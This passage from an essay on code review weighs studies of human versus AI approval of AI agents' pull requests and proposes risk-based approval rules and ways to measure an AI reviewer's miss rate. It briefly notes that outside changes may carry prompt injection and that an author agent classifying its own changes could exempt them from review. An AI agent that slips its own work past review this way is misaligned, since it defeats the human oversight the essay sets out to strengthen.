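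His conclusion is narrower than his title suggests. He would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture, regulated code, and changes whose correctness depends on requirements that no agent has received. He argues that agent approval should be the default for everything else, including ordinary features, bug fixes and dependency updates.

### The case for keeping a person in charge

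Pereira and colleagues conclude the opposite from their benchmark. Because the best systems found only a third of the known defects, they advise that agents should assist human reviewers, "not gate merges".

A "gate" can block code or approve it, and the evidence bears on these two uses differently. A reviewer that misses two-thirds of defects is a poor approver, but as a blocking check alongside a person, it would still stop the other third. An argument against using it that way would have to be based on its false alarms.

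Their figures also can't show that people do better, because the benchmark contains only bugs that people had let through. Newer models with access to the repository have caught about twice as many such bugs. The advice still counts against Monperrus because even those newer reviewers miss many bugs, some of which a second reader can catch. It counts for less if the second reader approves without looking.

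Kamalı and colleagues propose that agents work at each of five stages and pass on what they learn, while people make the key decisions. The stages are creating the pull request, adding information to it, choosing a reviewer, reviewing with AI help, and looking back at the result. A reviewer can't judge a change whose purpose nobody wrote down, so better information at the first stage should improve the review at the fourth.

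Nobody has tested this vision as a whole. It resembles Monperrus's plan more than either side's conclusion suggests, since both would have reviewers supervise agents. The plans differ mainly over ordinary changes. Monperrus would let an agent's approval settle most of them, while Kamalı and colleagues want AI to reduce coordination work without taking over decisions that belong to people. Their plan relies on those people paying attention, and they list automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, among its unsolved problems.

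### How closely people read agents' code

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each. People had written all the code, and the researchers then added faults. Some participants saw certain passages labelled as generated by a fictional AI tool, while others saw the same passages without a label.

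Participants looked longer at labelled code. They spent about 5 seconds more on one six-line passage, which took 15 seconds without the label, and 15 seconds (60%) more on a 25-line passage. The length of their eye movements, which the researchers used to measure thoroughness, didn't change. Several participants said they had read the labelled code more carefully, but they seem to have spent more time on it without reading it in finer detail.

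The label also included a highlight and the prompt that had supposedly produced the code. Fourteen participants used the prompt in their review, so some of the extra time may have gone into comparing the code with it. More importantly, Khojah and colleagues didn't check who found the added faults, so we can't tell whether people catch bugs in code they believe an AI wrote. The experiment does show that they don't automatically skim such code, at least in a quiet room with up to ten minutes per file. It didn't test how they read when dozens of changes are waiting.

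Reviewers' tone is weaker evidence of attention. In *More Code, Less Reuse*, Huang, Jaisri and colleagues (2026) studied 3,858 pull requests in popular Python projects. Comments on agents' changes were more often neutral or joyful than comments on people's changes, and less often angry or disgusted. They were also more often sad, which fits poorly with the idea that reviewers were simply pleased.

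In one of these projects, crewAI, the team also measured how closely new functions resembled existing ones. For each pull request, a model turned every function into a list of numbers, and the score was the closest match between any new function and any old one:

MRS = max over new functions f, max over existing functions g, of cos(v(f), v(g))

Here v(f) is the list of numbers for function f, and the cosine is higher for more similar functions. Agents' pull requests averaged 0.29, compared with 0.15 for people's. Huang and colleagues infer that reviewers are less vigilant when code looks plausible, so they miss duplicated logic. That is possible, but the researchers never checked whether reviewers had missed the duplication in particular changes. A polite comment can still ask for a correction, and reviewers may see no point in being angry with a program. Huang and colleagues also don't explain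 how they scored pull requests that add no functions. If they counted these as zero, agents could average higher just by adding functions more often.

The best evidence about review under pressure comes from a software company that set out in June 2025 to double its merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. The number of pull requests had grown 3.1 times since early 2025, but the number of human reviewers had grown only 1.5 times.

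| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| A human review that includes a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| A human approval without a comment | 50% | 50% |

If the percentages and the volumes start from about the same time, the number of pull requests with a written human comment grew by roughly two-thirds, while the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. The typical reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month but gave twice as many approvals without a comment as before. This pattern is what one would expect from reviewers who have run out of time, though an approval without a comment can also follow careful reading.

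Among changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month, AI-authored ones were as likely as others to get a human review. They received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge. Reviewers scrutinized all changes less because of the volume of work, rather than treating agents' code more lightly.

Late in the study period, the company began to approve some changes automatically after an AI review. Reverts remained stable as a share of all pull requests, and developers weren't disproportionately likely to open a bug fix after an AI-authored change. He et al. treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but caution that these measures miss many defects and that the company may have used AI for safer changes. Their revert measure counts pull requests that undo earlier work but doesn't identify which changes they undid,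 so it can't show whether the automatically approved changes were reverted more often than the rest.

Other studies differ on how much people engage with agents' code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations and reports that human comments per thousand lines fell for both AI-written and other changes. AI-written changes received human reviews less often, by a median of 8 percentage points, but the gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor. In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found no outside review or comment on 79% of merged pull requests that people had produced with AI. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that four of the five agents it studied drew more comments than people did. Comments are a poor measure of missed faults, so none of these studies can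 provide the detection rate needed to choose between human and AI approval.

### Reviewing with and without AI comments

Yang and colleagues summarise a controlled experiment in which expert developers reviewed code with the help of AI-generated reviews. The experts found a larger number of minor problems but not of serious ones, and they didn't finish sooner or feel more confident. The AI's comments drew their attention to the places it had flagged. Kamalı and colleagues cite the same pattern.

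The calculation for a person with AI advice assumed that the person catches half of whatever the AI missed, and this result undermines that assumption. A reader who spends the time checking the AI's findings may find fewer problems of their own. A team could avoid this by having people write down their findings before they see the AI's, although this would take more of their time. An AI that finds more serious bugs might also produce a better result, so the experiment is worth repeating with current models.

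Khojah and colleagues describe an earlier eye-tracking study in which reviewers shifted their gaze from the code to the tests when told that a machine had written the patch. That shift is risky when the same agent wrote both, because the tests may reflect the same misunderstanding as the code.

### Sorting changes by risk

Nobody can read every change closely, so teams have to choose which ones get a person's attention. Yang and colleagues think their evidence justifies merging without human review only when a change is narrow and has minor consequences. For consequential changes, they want an accountable person to make the final decision. For companies, He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which pull requests may skip human review and keeping track of the code that people no longer read. The rules below draw on this advice and on the weaknesses described in earlier sections.

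| Kind of change | Who approves it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Payments, permissions, personal data or deletion | A person, with AI advice | A fault can do serious or lasting harm |
| Tests, build settings, reviewer instructions or these rules | A person | A fault weakens the checks on later changes |
| Behaviour that other files or projects rely on | A person who knows the callers | The evidence is outside the diff |
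| Bug fixes, and large or mixed changes | A person, with an AI check that can block | AI reviewers miss more here |
| Small changes of one kind that are easy to undo | The AI, if it has passed tests on that kind of change | A fault is likely to be cheap and brief |

Monperrus includes bug fixes among the changes an agent can approve, but in Yang and colleagues' study the odds of detection were only about half as high for bug fixes. The label "bug fix" doesn't mean a change is low risk, though a one-line correction with no outside callers may still be safe enough for an agent to approve.

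Size alone is also a poor guide. The change from seconds to milliseconds in the session example alters two lines and a test, so a rule based on size would let the AI approve it. A rule that checks for callers in other files would find the worker and send the change to a person.

An ordinary program should sort changes by file path, size and known callers, and apply the strictest rule that any part of a change triggers. If the author agent classified its own work, its misunderstanding of a change could also exempt that change from review. Changes of any size from strangers should go to a person, because they may contain prompt injection.

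### What to measure before an AI may approve

A team needs to know how many of the changes an AI approves in a given class would be faulty. Let p be the share of the class that is faulty, m the share of faulty changes that the AI approves, and f the share of sound changes that it flags. The faulty share of approved changes is then

q = pm / [pm + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Suppose an AI reviewer misses 28% of faulty changes, which is about the best published result, and flags 20% of sound ones. If 15% of the changes it reviews are faulty, 5.8% of those it approves will be faulty. In a low-risk class where only 2% are faulty, 0.7% of those it approves will be. The rate is lower mainly because the class had few faults to begin with, so choosing which class of changes the AI may approve matters at least as much as choosing the reviewer.

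A team can estimate m by planting known defects in copies of real changes and counting how many the AI approves. The team never merges these copies. Monperrus proposes recall on such planted defects as one measure of an AI reviewer. Crupi and colleagues' results suggest that artificial bugs are easier to catch, so the best defects to plant are probably real bugs that reviewers missed in the same project, put back into the pull requests that introduced them. The test also needs sound changes, because otherwise an AI that rejects everything would pass.

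A small test can't show that an AI reviewer meets a strict standard. If an AI catches all of n seeded defects, the team can be 95% confident only that its true miss rate is below about 3/n, so an AI that catches 30 out of 30 could still miss nearly 10% of defects. In the class where 15% of changes are faulty, keeping the faulty share of approvals under 1% requires a miss rate below 4.6%, and the AI would have to catch 64 out of 64 seeded defects to demonstrate that.

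Seeded defects may not resemble the mistakes that author agents make, so the team should also audit a random sample of the changes the AI approved. The auditors should not see the AI's verdict, and they should record what they checked, because the team would learn nothing from a bare approval. Auditors also miss defects. If they find none in 150 approved changes, the share of approved changes with defects is probably below 2%, assuming they catch every defect. If they catch only half, the limit is 4%. Mixing a few seeded defects into the audit would show what share of defects the auditors miss.

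Later reverts and bug fixes reveal faults that both the AI and the auditors missed. Monperrus uses the term "escape rate" for the share of defects that reach users despite an agent's approval. To calculate it for each class of changes, a team has to trace every revert or fix back to the change that caused the problem. The team should also keep sending a random portion of each class to human reviewers, to compare AI and human approvals of similar work. However, reverts can take months to appear. If 0.7% of approved changes were faulty, 1,000 approvals would include about seven faulty changes, and some of those might not be discovered until long after approval.

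These results apply only to the model, prompt and tools that the team tested. When Yang and colleagues compared models, a better model sometimes missed up to 8.9% of bugs that the old one had caught. A team that changes its reviewer should therefore repeat the seeded tests before the new one approves anything.
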